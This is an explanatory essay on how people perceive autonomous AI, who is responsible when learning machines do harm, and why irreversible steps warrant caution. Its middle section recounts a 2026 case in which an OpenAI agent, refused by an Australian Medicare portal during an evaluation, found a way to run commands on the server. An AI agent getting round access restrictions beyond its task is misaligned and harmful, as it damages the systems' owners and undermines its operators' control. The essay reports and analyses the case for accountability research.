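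Autonomy had the more consistent effect on whether people saw AI as dangerous, while feelings did more to change people's idea of what Corion is. The meta-analysis, which pools 42 effects from all four experiments, found a larger average effect for sentience (0.90) than for autonomy (0.70). But that average covers seven outcomes, and the large effects among them are on how much mind, feeling and autonomy people saw in Corion.

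### Could the ban questions have caught a wish for control?

People who read about an autonomous Corion were more worried about AI than other participants, but they did not support bans any more strongly. The experiments are a poor test of whether fear of autonomy leads people to demand rules, so this result is only weak evidence that it does not.

In Experiment 1, people who perceived more harm also tended to support bans more, with a correlation of 0.51. If the extra fear carried over to bans only in proportion to this correlation, it would raise support by about 0.28 × 0.51, or 0.14. The observed increase was 0.12. An effect of that size could easily be real, but 254 people are far too few to distinguish it from chance. In Experiment 4, the same calculation gives about 0.06, which a study of even 1,451 people would usually fail to detect. The estimate there was practically zero, so any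 effect of autonomy on support for bans is very weak.

The content of the three questions is a bigger problem. One asked about a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, which has little to do with an assistant that turns itself on. Another asked about a ban on developing sentience in AI. Someone alarmed by Corion might want an off switch, a licence for its maker or a rule that a person must approve each new goal, and could want all of these while opposing bans as excessive.

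The scale can register a change of opinion, since the sentient Corion raised support for bans by 0.30 in Experiment 2. Pauketat and colleagues also got consistent results when they repeated their analysis without the question about sentience. However, the scale registered opposite changes in Experiments 2 and 3, and the sensible reading is that autonomy did not noticeably increase support for these particular bans. The experiments did not test whether autonomy makes people want more human oversight.

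An earlier experiment did find an effect on policy views. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as more threatening, had more negative attitudes towards them and was more opposed to robotics research.

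The results may diverge because the machines were described differently. Corion acts without instructions, but nobody tells it to stop and it never refuses an order. The robots in the video could disobey, which is much closer to loss of control. People may plausibly accept a machine that acts unasked more readily than one that can ignore them. Disobedience is the most likely explanation, but it isn't certain, because the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the use of film, the presence of physical robots and nine years of news about AI. None of the experiments discussed here varied independence and disobedience separately.

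### Suspicion of autonomous apps

Autonomy can also make people suspicious of whoever is behind a machine. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies of conspiracy beliefs about AI, with 1,897 participants in total. Some of these beliefs are that powerful people secretly use AI to watch and control citizens, and others are that AI itself is plotting against humanity. People who held one kind tended to hold the other (a correlation of 0.78), and the researchers combined them into one score.

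The first study was a survey of 300 Americans. Those who thought AI could operate without human help held more conspiracy beliefs, with a correlation of 0.32. How intelligent they thought AI was made no clear difference, and neither did how easily they thought laypeople could understand its decisions. This is a little surprising, because people often cite superior intelligence or opaque "black boxes" as the reason to fear AI.

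Zhao and colleagues then tested which feelings connect autonomy with suspicion, using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things runs through a third. Only a sense of threat to society consistently mediated the link. Feeling personally threatened or powerless did not, and a lack of control over one's own life played a small part that was barely statistically significant. Few participants felt powerless because of AI (the average was 2 on a scale from 1 to 7). The British respondents who saw no way to influence AI's development were describing something different, since people can think they have no say over a technology without feeling that it has made them helpless.

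A survey cannot show which came first, so the other three studies were experiments. Participants read about a shopping app (ShopWise) or a banking assistant (ChatBanker) that either needed instructions or information from users or worked without them. The app also served either its users' interests or those of the company behind it. Autonomy raised conspiracy beliefs in all three experiments, and the reported averages imply effects of roughly 0.59, 0.35 and 0.43. The last experiment covered the United States and China, and the effect of autonomy did not differ reliably between them.

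These effects are larger than those of Corion's autonomy, but there are reasons to discount them. The researchers presented the danger of autonomy through privacy, and one of the conspiracy items was that ShopWise collects personal information to control society. Participants who had just read about an app taking data without asking could have agreed with that item because of privacy concerns alone. In the survey, another item was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly, which many well-informed people would consider at least partly true. Average agreement also stayed below the middle of the scale in every group, so autonomy made people less sure that there was no conspiracy but did not, on average, lead them to believe in one.

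The other feature, whose interests the app serves, often affected the sense of threat more than autonomy did. In the study of both countries, perceived threat to society averaged 3.5 when the app served its developers and 2.5 when it served its users. Greater autonomy raised it only from 2.8 to 3.2. Interests also mattered more with the banking assistant, though its descriptions differed only slightly in autonomy. Autonomy mattered more with the first version of the shopping app. The larger effect of interests in most of these cases fits the polls, in which more people feared the humans behind AI than the AI itself. Still, autonomy generally raised suspicion whether or not the app served the user's interests.

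### Danger, and the loss of what sets humans apart

An autonomous machine can threaten people in two ways. It could injure them, take their jobs or use up resources, which psychologists call realistic threats. It may also seem to take away something that makes humans special, even if it never harms anyone, which psychologists call a symbolic or identity threat.

The two concerns call for different remedies. A reliable off switch should calm someone who fears danger, but not someone who dislikes the idea of a machine having its own goals. Similarly, a perfectly obedient robot that seems almost human should disturb only the second person, and a dull automatic lorry that has stopped responding to its controls should disturb only the first. The fear that machines will escape control is mainly about danger, so we would learn little about it from these experiments if most of the reaction to autonomy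 were really about human uniqueness.

Złotowski and colleagues found that autonomous robots raised both kinds of threat, and that both helped explain opposition to robots and robotics research. Realistic threats were often the stronger explanation. Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Stay back, clever thing!*, a laboratory study of 125 participants. People's sense of control over the situation and their beliefs about human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt by autonomous technology. These are correlations, so feeling threatened may have led people to report less control.

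The results for sentience fit both explanations, that people fear danger and that they fear losing their uniqueness. In the two largest experiments, a Corion with feelings did not alarm people. If feelings seem very human to them, this suggests that they mainly fear danger. But Pauketat and colleagues cite research showing that people think they share pain and sensation with chimpanzees and chickens, and tend to see self-government as uniquely human. Autonomy should then threaten human uniqueness, and feelings should matter little. The perceived-harm questions cannot show which explanation is right because they do not separate the two kinds of threat.

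Złotowski and colleagues provide the best evidence because they varied autonomy and then measured each threat separately. Their results favour danger as the reason autonomy feels threatening, but only moderately, and the study used robot videos made before most people had talked to a chatbot.

### The limits of invented machines

Corion is either completely independent or unable to turn itself on. Real systems fall in between. An AI agent may choose its own steps for an hour, but only after somebody has given it a task, and its owner can usually interrupt it. If going from 12 to 75 on a scale of autonomy changes people's fear by 0.11 to 0.28, the difference in autonomy between two real products ought to change it by less.

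Participants also had no experience with the machines they read about. Nobody had relied on Corion for a year, lost money through it or discovered that it ignored an instruction. Such experiences might frighten people far more than a page of text, or might reassure them. Participants answered minutes after reading, so the experiments do not show whether the added fear lasted until the next day. Both research teams acknowledge that people may react differently to real machines than to fictional ones.

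The wording of the Corion experiments may also have affected how readers saw the machine. Only the autonomous Corion "decided to change their goal", a phrase that would normally describe a person, and people who read about that version saw much more mind in it. The effect of human-like language is therefore difficult to separate from the effect of autonomy in these experiments. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines the effect of such language directly.

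None of these experiments compared a machine that changes through experience with one that stays as its makers built it, while keeping everything else the same. The autonomous Corion reads about the world, but it also starts itself and changes its goals. The versions of ShopWise differ only in how much they need from their users. The evidence that people fear self-learning machines because they learn is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they fear autonomous ones.

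In everyday use, nobody tells people how autonomous a chatbot is, so they judge by what it does. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react when ChatGPT produces nonsense. Users with a computer science background or a lot of practice took a strange answer for an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, although it was no more autonomous with them than with the other users, and this gave them an uncanny feeling and a general fear of AI. This difference may partly explain why frequent AI users report less worry about it in polls.

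## Who is held to account when a learning machine does harm

If a machine acts of its own accord, it is not obvious who should answer for the harm it does. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed, because the makers and users of machines that learn during use cannot predict or control everything those machines do.

### How the argument works

Matthias starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an action only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives to choose from. The maker of an ordinary machine passes this control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. A candle's owner is therefore to blame if he burns his house down while using it normally. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because candles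 do not normally explode.

Sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be blamed for the harm it does. Suppose a technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Most people would not blame the technician or anyone else, and society would bear the cost.

Matthias thinks that learning machines will make such cases common. He imagines a Mars vehicle that steers itself, using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and records of how hard each crossing was. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say he gave no command, and the programmer can say the method was sound and the decision depended on what the vehicle recorded after it landed. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he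 misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since installation, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay.

Better engineering would not remove the problem, because some of these machines learn by making mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, some of which will turn out badly, and adjusts itself according to the results. Human supervision is often impractical too. The machine may work too fast for a person to follow, or it may be diagnosing lung cancer in a remote area because no specialist is available there. Matthias adds that people will not give these machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the same work. He concludes that a growing class of harms occurs without anyone having had enough control to deserve blame.

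### Negligence, strict liability and promises made in advance

This argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this action" to "nobody is to blame for it". People often blame someone for taking a risk even though he could not have known exactly what would happen. A man who drives through a village at twice the speed limit does not know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. He is still negligent, because he failed to take reasonable care against a kind of harm he could foresee.

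Matthias rejects statistical foresight, such as knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, because it does not guarantee that a particular lift will not fail. But reasonable care does not require a guarantee. In another of his examples, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Although the manufacturer could not have foreseen that collision, it could have foreseen that a toy which changes its own way of walking might sometimes move too fast, and it could have limited the toy's speed. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point", though it may be the point that matters to a passenger whose lift fails.

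In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies. Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, compared the agents' developers, with some hesitation, to the owner of a tiger who puts no lock on its cage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). The owner didn't intend the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, and is responsible for the missing lock.

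A tiger might escape even if its owner fitted a good lock and so was not negligent. Strict liability covers this case. The person who keeps or sells a dangerous thing must pay for the harm it causes, whether or not he was careless, and many legal systems treat the keepers of wild animals this way. The victim gets compensation without having to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. Strict liability does not refute the claim that nobody is to blame, since the keeper can owe money without deserving blame, but it shows that someone can still be held accountable. Matthias deliberately discusses moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is.

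A company could also accept responsibility in advance, much as a guarantor agrees to repay a loan if the borrower does not. It could promise to explain and repair whatever its learning machine does, including things nobody foresaw. Something similar is already part of the argument, since the user of an ordinary machine accepts responsibility by switching it on. The value of the promise would depend on the company's money and its willingness to keep its word.

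Makers also have more control over some machines than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. The lift keeps learning after it leaves the factory, but most of today's AI models do not, so a developer can test the same network that its customers will use. Testing cannot cover every situation, and an agent that chooses its own steps can still do things its developer didn't expect. But in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig points out that people give the agent its task, its tools and its passwords. A developer can withhold internet access without having to predict what an agent would do with it.

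A learning machine could therefore do harm for which nobody is to blame, but this should be fairly rare. It happens only when the developer took every reasonable precaution and nobody could have expected that kind of harm. Fewer kinds of harm qualify over time, because once one agent has broken into a website, no developer can say that such a break-in was unforeseeable.

### The problem of intent in criminal law

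Criminal law comes closer to having a gap, because many offences require a guilty state of mind. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, refers to people who act "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official quoted in the Los Angeles Times, saw no indication that the companies had told their agents to enter anyone else's network, and thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intention to its developer. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes.

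Under Australian law, an AI agent is not a legal person and so cannot have intent or knowledge, according to Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). A prosecutor has to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it. This will be very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither ordered nor foresaw.

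Lawyers disagree about whether this rules out a prosecution. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, so a prosecutor would look at what the company knew before the test rather than what it wanted the agent to do. Victims can also sue, which usually requires less proof of anyone's state of mind.

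### The public's preference for a human decision

Surveys show that people want a human to make important decisions. In July 2026, Rutgers University asked 5,154 American adults about using AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision in any of these cases, and between 45% and 54% did not want AI involved at all. People were somewhat more willing to let AI assist, with 34% accepting this in hiring and 26% in parole decisions. About three quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to judge people. The participants were online volunteers, chosen and weighted to resemble the population, so the percentages are less certain than the large sample suggests.

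*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) shows how such views changed in Switzerland after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, using quotas and weights to match the Swiss population. They asked who should make each of seven decisions, ranging from spotting fake news to releasing a prisoner. The table gives the average answers across all seven.

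| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who checks and can step in | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Most people still favoured some combination of human and machine in 2023, but the share who wanted AI kept out had risen by 7.5 percentage points. Support fell most for letting AI decide while a human checks, which is how many companies now supervise their AI. For the most serious decisions, such as releasing a prisoner or ending a patient's therapy, about 40% wanted only humans involved.

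Baumann and colleagues cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the change, because everyone in Switzerland lived through the same 17 months, leaving no comparison group. The figures are also more than three years old. But the study is especially useful here because, before asking about the seven decisions, the researchers told participants to think about current AI and its obvious further developments, not about Skynet or HAL 9000. People evidently want a human in charge even when they are not thinking about machines that escape control.

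One reason may be that a human can explain a refused loan and take the blame for a bad one, but people may also think that humans judge more accurately or show more sympathy. The surveys asked who should decide, not who should answer for the result. A human signature also doesn't guarantee real accountability. A clerk who approves hundreds of automated recommendations a day gives the public someone to blame, but she may have no more control over them than the technician had over the Mars vehicle.

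Neither survey asked people to divide the blame for a particular accident between the user, the developer and the machine, so neither can show directly whether the public sees a responsibility gap. The evidence on trust suggests that many people would blame the company first, although distrusting a company's leaders is not the same as blaming them for harm their machine did. In September 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had not so much trust (29%) or none at all (45%) in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. This distrust makes a company's promise to answer for every harm a doubtful remedy, because the promise will not reassure people who don't trust the leaders making it.

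### The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which an agent had to find information about public spending on medicine. Its search included a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the restrictions, which OpenAI had not asked it to do. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

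Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent got in in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

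OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the break-in, it emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September, nine days after the email was sent.

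OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his appearance before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The hearing covered both the break-in and the company's conduct afterwards. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* give his explanations. The table also includes the government's questions to its own agencies.

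| Who had to answer | For what | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agent's entry into the portal | It said the agent's actions were unintended, apologised, and added precautions to its training environments |
| OpenAI | The delay in telling the government | It had wanted to understand the facts first, and accepted that it should have shared partial information sooner |
| OpenAI | Sending the news to a general inbox | Staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts |
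| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | His company's conduct, in person | He declined to appear and sent Kwon |
| Australian government agencies | Failing to notice the break-in | The government ordered a review, and later a check of all its systems for similar weaknesses |

Politicians described the agent as if it were a burglar, but they and outside experts demanded an explanation from the company. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that Australia should prosecute OpenAI and that its officers should be held accountable. He said the company could have prevented the break-in by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University objected to calling the agent "misaligned", because developers program such models to overcome obstacles. None of these politicians and academics seems to have thought that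 the agent's autonomy left nobody to blame, though they are not a representative sample of the public.

The case also fits the original argument poorly. OpenAI both built and was operating the agent, so there was no separate user to share the blame. The company could also have restricted the agent's internet access even if it could not predict what the agent would do there. OpenAI has a better excuse for not foreseeing the break-in, which happened before the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face made the danger widely known. That excuse does not apply to the 29 days of silence in August and September, when people at OpenAI knew about the break-in and decided how to respond.

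The more serious gap was in information, because an accountable company is of little use to a victim who does not know that anything has happened. Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, but also suggested that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites.

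OpenAI has explained what happened and apologised, but Services Australia had to do much of the repair work. By November, nobody had faced a criminal charge. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* notes that Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

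On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including one to consider reforming criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its AI model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm or could have predicted exactly what the model would do.

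## Why a change that cannot be undone weighs more

After the break-in at the Medicare portal, Services Australia could take the website offline, and OpenAI could explain and apologise. Those remedies helped because people could still act and repair most of the damage. An accountable company can do much less about a change that nobody can reverse.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is in one sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. A broken cup stays broken even if its owner buys an identical one. People who call AI irreversible must mean something narrower. They may mean that nobody can recall a model, that society depends on it too much to stop using it, or that people have lost the power to decide.

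### What could become permanent

A developer cannot recall a model once other people have copied its weights. The weights are a computer file. If the developer publishes the file or a thief steals it, the developer can ask websites to remove it but cannot delete it from strangers' hard drives or count the copies. One surviving copy is enough to run the model again. The release is then permanent, but it may not cause lasting harm, since the model may be fairly harmless or people may build defences against it.

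Dependence on a system can make it hard to give up, even when it is easy to switch off. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system schedule its operations for fifteen years. The manager could switch it off in a minute, but the staff who knew how to schedule operations by hand have retired, and going back would mean months of cancelled operations, so the hospital never does.

Losing the power to decide is worse than a leak or an expensive dependence, because people need that power to repair everything else. After a leak, or while depending on an expensive system, people can still pass laws and change their minds. They could lose that power if a machine defeated every attempt to stop it, or passively, if courts and parliaments could no longer overrule the systems they relied on.

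Each of these can happen without the others. A leaked model may have no one depending on it, and a company may depend heavily on a model that its supplier could delete tomorrow. They also need different remedies. A hospital that keeps a few people trained in the old methods can more easily stop depending on a model, but this does nothing about a leaked file.

Sunstein also distinguishes two reasons to care about permanence. One is lost flexibility, since people may later want to choose differently. The other is that some things are unlike anything that could replace them. The hospital's problem is lost flexibility, which could be given a price. People's power to govern themselves seems irreplaceable in the second sense, and money would be an odd compensation for losing it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds a case in which something can be done about a loss but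 outsiders can never know whether it is enough.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why societies struggle to steer a technology away from harm. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

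A town council in 1900 could have banned cars without much protest, but it could not have foreseen suburbs, smog and traffic deaths. A council today can list these harms, but its residents have chosen their homes and jobs assuming they can drive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and groups form with an interest in keeping it. By the time regulators know which controls they want, those groups are strong enough to block them.

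Technology Liberation Front treats the dilemma as, in a sense, another name for the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. But passing laws faster would help only with the later half of the dilemma, because a parliament in 1900 that could pass a law overnight would still not have known what to put in it.

In Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), Evgeny Morozov describes a trade-off between knowing a technology's effects and being able to influence it. If he is right, there may be a middle period in which people know enough to act and can still do so without too much disruption. Even entrenched technologies can sometimes be removed. Governments took lead out of petrol and phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, although whole industries had relied on both. Removing lead took decades.

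The dilemma fits AI only in part. People were writing about runaway machines long before anyone could build one, whereas nobody had a detailed theory of traffic jams before there were cars. Regulators of AI have plenty of predictions but do not know which to believe. The later half of the dilemma fits better, since companies are already reorganising their work around AI. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can easily correct when they turn out badly. On that advice, a model that runs only on its developer's computers is a better choice than the same model with its weights published. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, connects his work with current concerns about responsible and accountable innovation.

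### The price of keeping a choice open

Economists have a way to calculate the value of postponing a permanent step. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, credits the idea to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and to Claude Henry, who all published in 1974. It applies when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

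Suppose a company can release an AI system now or wait a year. Releasing it now yields 10 in the first year, in a unit that counts both money and harm. After that, the system yields another 30 if it is safe (probability 0.7) or loses 40 if it is harmful (probability 0.3). The table gives the average result of each plan.

| Plan | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, permanently | 10 + (0.7 × 30) − (0.3 × 40) | 19 |
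| Wait, learn whether it is safe, release only if it is | 0.7 × 30 | 21 |
| Release now, learn, withdraw it if it is harmful | 10 + (0.7 × 30) | 31 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | (0.7 × 30) − (0.3 × 40) | 9 |

If the company can withdraw the system before it does harm, releasing it now is clearly best. If the release is permanent, waiting is better, even with the same system and odds, because the company gives up 10 but avoids an average loss of 12. The company doesn't have to be averse to risk to prefer waiting, since the calculation uses only averages. If it would learn nothing by waiting, it should release the system now, permanent or not, because releasing yields an average of 19 and waiting yields 9.

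In this example the quasi-option value is 12, the difference between waiting with the prospect of learning (21) and waiting without it (9). People can easily confuse this with the overall advantage of waiting over immediate release, which is only 2 (21 minus 19). Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accuse the economist A. Myrick Freeman of this confusion. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the overall advantage of waiting can be. If an immediate release earned 13 instead of 10, it would be worth 22, more than waiting. With the original earnings of 10, it would still beat waiting, by 26 to 24, if the probability of harm were 0.2. Arrow and Fisher said that a permanent step can be the right one, and that irreversibility reduces its benefits without ruling it out.

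The same calculation can account for customers' dependence on a system. If they would lose 15 by leaving one that turns out to be harmful, releasing it now is worth 31 − (0.3 × 15), or 26.5, which is still better than waiting. Once leaving means losing more than about 33, waiting is better. Above 40, customers would lose less by putting up with the harm, so nobody will leave and the change will stay in place even though it could be undone.

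The table cannot account for losing the power to decide, because every row is based on the assumption that somebody will still make the choices next year. A step that might end that power risks the value of all later choices, not just the choice about one product. The calculation therefore understates what people could lose, though nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

### What waiting can teach about AI

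The result depends most on the assumption that the company learns something while it waits. Freeman and, separately, the economists Miller and Lad disputed this, because sometimes people can find out what a step will do only by taking it. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for going ahead, at least on a small scale, but they reply that most decisions in their field are different. A biologist can study the medicinal value of the plants in a valley without anyone first building a dam there.

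Both assumptions hold for parts of AI. Testers can examine whether a model hides its behaviour or breaks into computers without releasing it. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal during an internal evaluation, so the company discovered the danger without involving a customer, but the test itself did some of the damage that tests are supposed to prevent. Testers can't learn in a laboratory what happens to a profession after ten years of reliance on AI, or what millions of people will do with a new model. OpenAI has long defended releasing its models gradually on the grounds that developers and the public learn from real use.

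A small release can be a good compromise. Suppose the company offers its system to a tenth of its customers, gains and harms shrink to a tenth, and the trial shows whether the system is safe. The company then earns 1 in the first year and an average of 21 from a full release later, but has a 0.3 probability of losing 4 because even the small release is permanent. The total is 20.8, nearly as good as learning by waiting. However, harm from a model does not always shrink with the number of users. If the company gives trial customers the weights, one of them can copy the weights for everybody, which would turn the trial into an unintended full release.

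The value of waiting also depends on how likely the tests are to settle the question. If the company will release the system even when a year of testing settles nothing, waiting is worth 9 plus 12 times the chance that testing does settle it. That beats an immediate permanent release only if the chance is above five in six, and few people who test AI would promise odds that high. A rival can also make waiting useless by releasing an equally dangerous system in the meantime, since the company then loses its early earnings without preventing any harm.

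Waiting therefore makes the most sense when a developer is about to publish a model's weights and testers know how to check for its most worrying abilities. Gradual dependence is the weakest case for waiting, because people can hardly study it until some of them depend on the machine. The useful precaution in that case is to keep it easy to stop using the machine.

### Jonas's case for caution, and Sunstein's objection

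The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that nobody could supply a figure like the example's 0.7 for the greatest dangers of technology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that the effects of modern technology reach much further than anyone can predict. He held that when serious forecasts conflict and the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one.

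Jonas compared technology with evolution, which proceeds by small steps and can tolerate mistakes. Engineers take large steps, and each one tends to commit people to the next, so care matters most at the beginning. His main reason for caution was moral. People may gamble with their own property and, within limits, with other people's, but not with the existence of humanity, even at good odds, because it isn't theirs to lose. Future people have not agreed to the bet, and if it goes wrong nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. A project that might really end humanity is therefore forbidden, however good its likely results.

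Sunstein's main objection to the precautionary principle, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that caution can also kill people. In its strong form, the principle makes those who create a possible risk prove that it is acceptable, and calls for regulation even where nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein rejects this because "it leads in no direction at all". Every course creates some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids all of them. If an AI system could find a cure ten years sooner, refusing to build it would mean the loss of the patients who die during those ten years, and that loss is also permanent.

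Jonas's defenders can answer that the two losses are not on the same scale. A society that refuses a technology can usually change its mind later, though too late for some of its members, while a society that has lost the power to decide can't. This is a good answer, but refusal is harder to reverse than it looks, because researchers leave for other countries and a rival may go ahead in the meantime. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can also be permanent, since people may have to buy equipment that has only one use.

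A more awkward problem for Jonas is that he wanted only serious possibilities of disaster to count, but gave no threshold for how likely they must be. With enough imagination, someone can connect almost any project with the end of the world, including research meant to make AI safer. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns whether loss of control is a serious possibility at all, so his rule guides people who already think it is but offers little to those who don't.

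Sunstein supports some forms of precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he calls the weaker versions of the precautionary principle sensible, including the rule in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he goes further and proposes that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should accept a cost now to keep the "option" of preventing it later. He would also take special precautions against catastrophes, partly because people fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss should count even when it is unlikely.

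Sunstein and Jonas still disagree about whether to limit what we give up for caution. Sunstein would pay a limited amount to keep a choice open and would want to know what the money bought. Jonas refuses any trade-off when the existence of humanity is at stake. Sunstein's objection applies to refusing every AI system that might have permanent effects, but not to a developer delaying the publication of a model's weights for six months, because the delay has drawbacks but leaves every later choice open.

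### How psychologists measure dread

These arguments concern how much weight permanence ought to have. Psychologists have studied how much weight ordinary people actually give it, mostly through the psychometric method. *Characterizing Perception of Ecological Risk* (McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic, 1995) describes the steps. Researchers list a wide range of hazards, choose traits that might make a hazard seem risky, and ask people to rate every hazard on every trait. They then use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find which traits are correlated. If people generally rate the same hazards as both uncontrollable and catastrophic, the two traits belong to one factor, and a single score can stand for both.

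Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues introduced the method in 1978 with 30 activities and technologies and nine traits, such as whether a risk is voluntary, controllable or new. Slovic later used longer lists and summed up the work in the review *Perception of risk* (1987). He called the main factor "dread risk". A hazard scores high on it if people dread it and see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, hard to reduce and a threat to future generations. A second factor, "unknown risk", combines newness with effects that are delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood by scientists. Dread risk mattered more, and the higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people judged it to be and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

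Loss of control over a self-learning machine has almost all the traits of a dread risk, but these studies did not include reversibility as a trait. The nearest traits were the threat to future generations and the difficulty of reducing the risk, and neither is the same as irreversibility. Nobody can do much to reduce the risk of hail, yet a garage can repair a dented car. A city can easily prevent the demolition of a medieval church but cannot undo it. The dread factor therefore shows that people fear uncontrollable catastrophes, but not that they fear them more because the damage is permanent.

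McDaniels and colleagues had 68 students at the University of British Columbia rate 65 things that might endanger nature, from acid rain to scuba diving, on 31 scales. One scale was for reversibility, meaning how far natural environments could return to their earlier condition. Factor analysis produced five factors, which the researchers named impact on species, human benefits, impact on humans, avoidability and knowledge of impacts. Reversibility did not form a factor of its own, so the students' ratings of it presumably moved with their ratings of other traits.

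In the group discussions before the survey, participants never mentioned personal dread. They talked about sadness, anger, disgust and frustration, and some came close to tears over threats to nature. Permanent loss may feel more like grief than fear, at least when people lose a forest. If the same is true of human self-government, a questionnaire about fear will miss part of what people feel about losing it.

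### What Germans made of AI beyond human control

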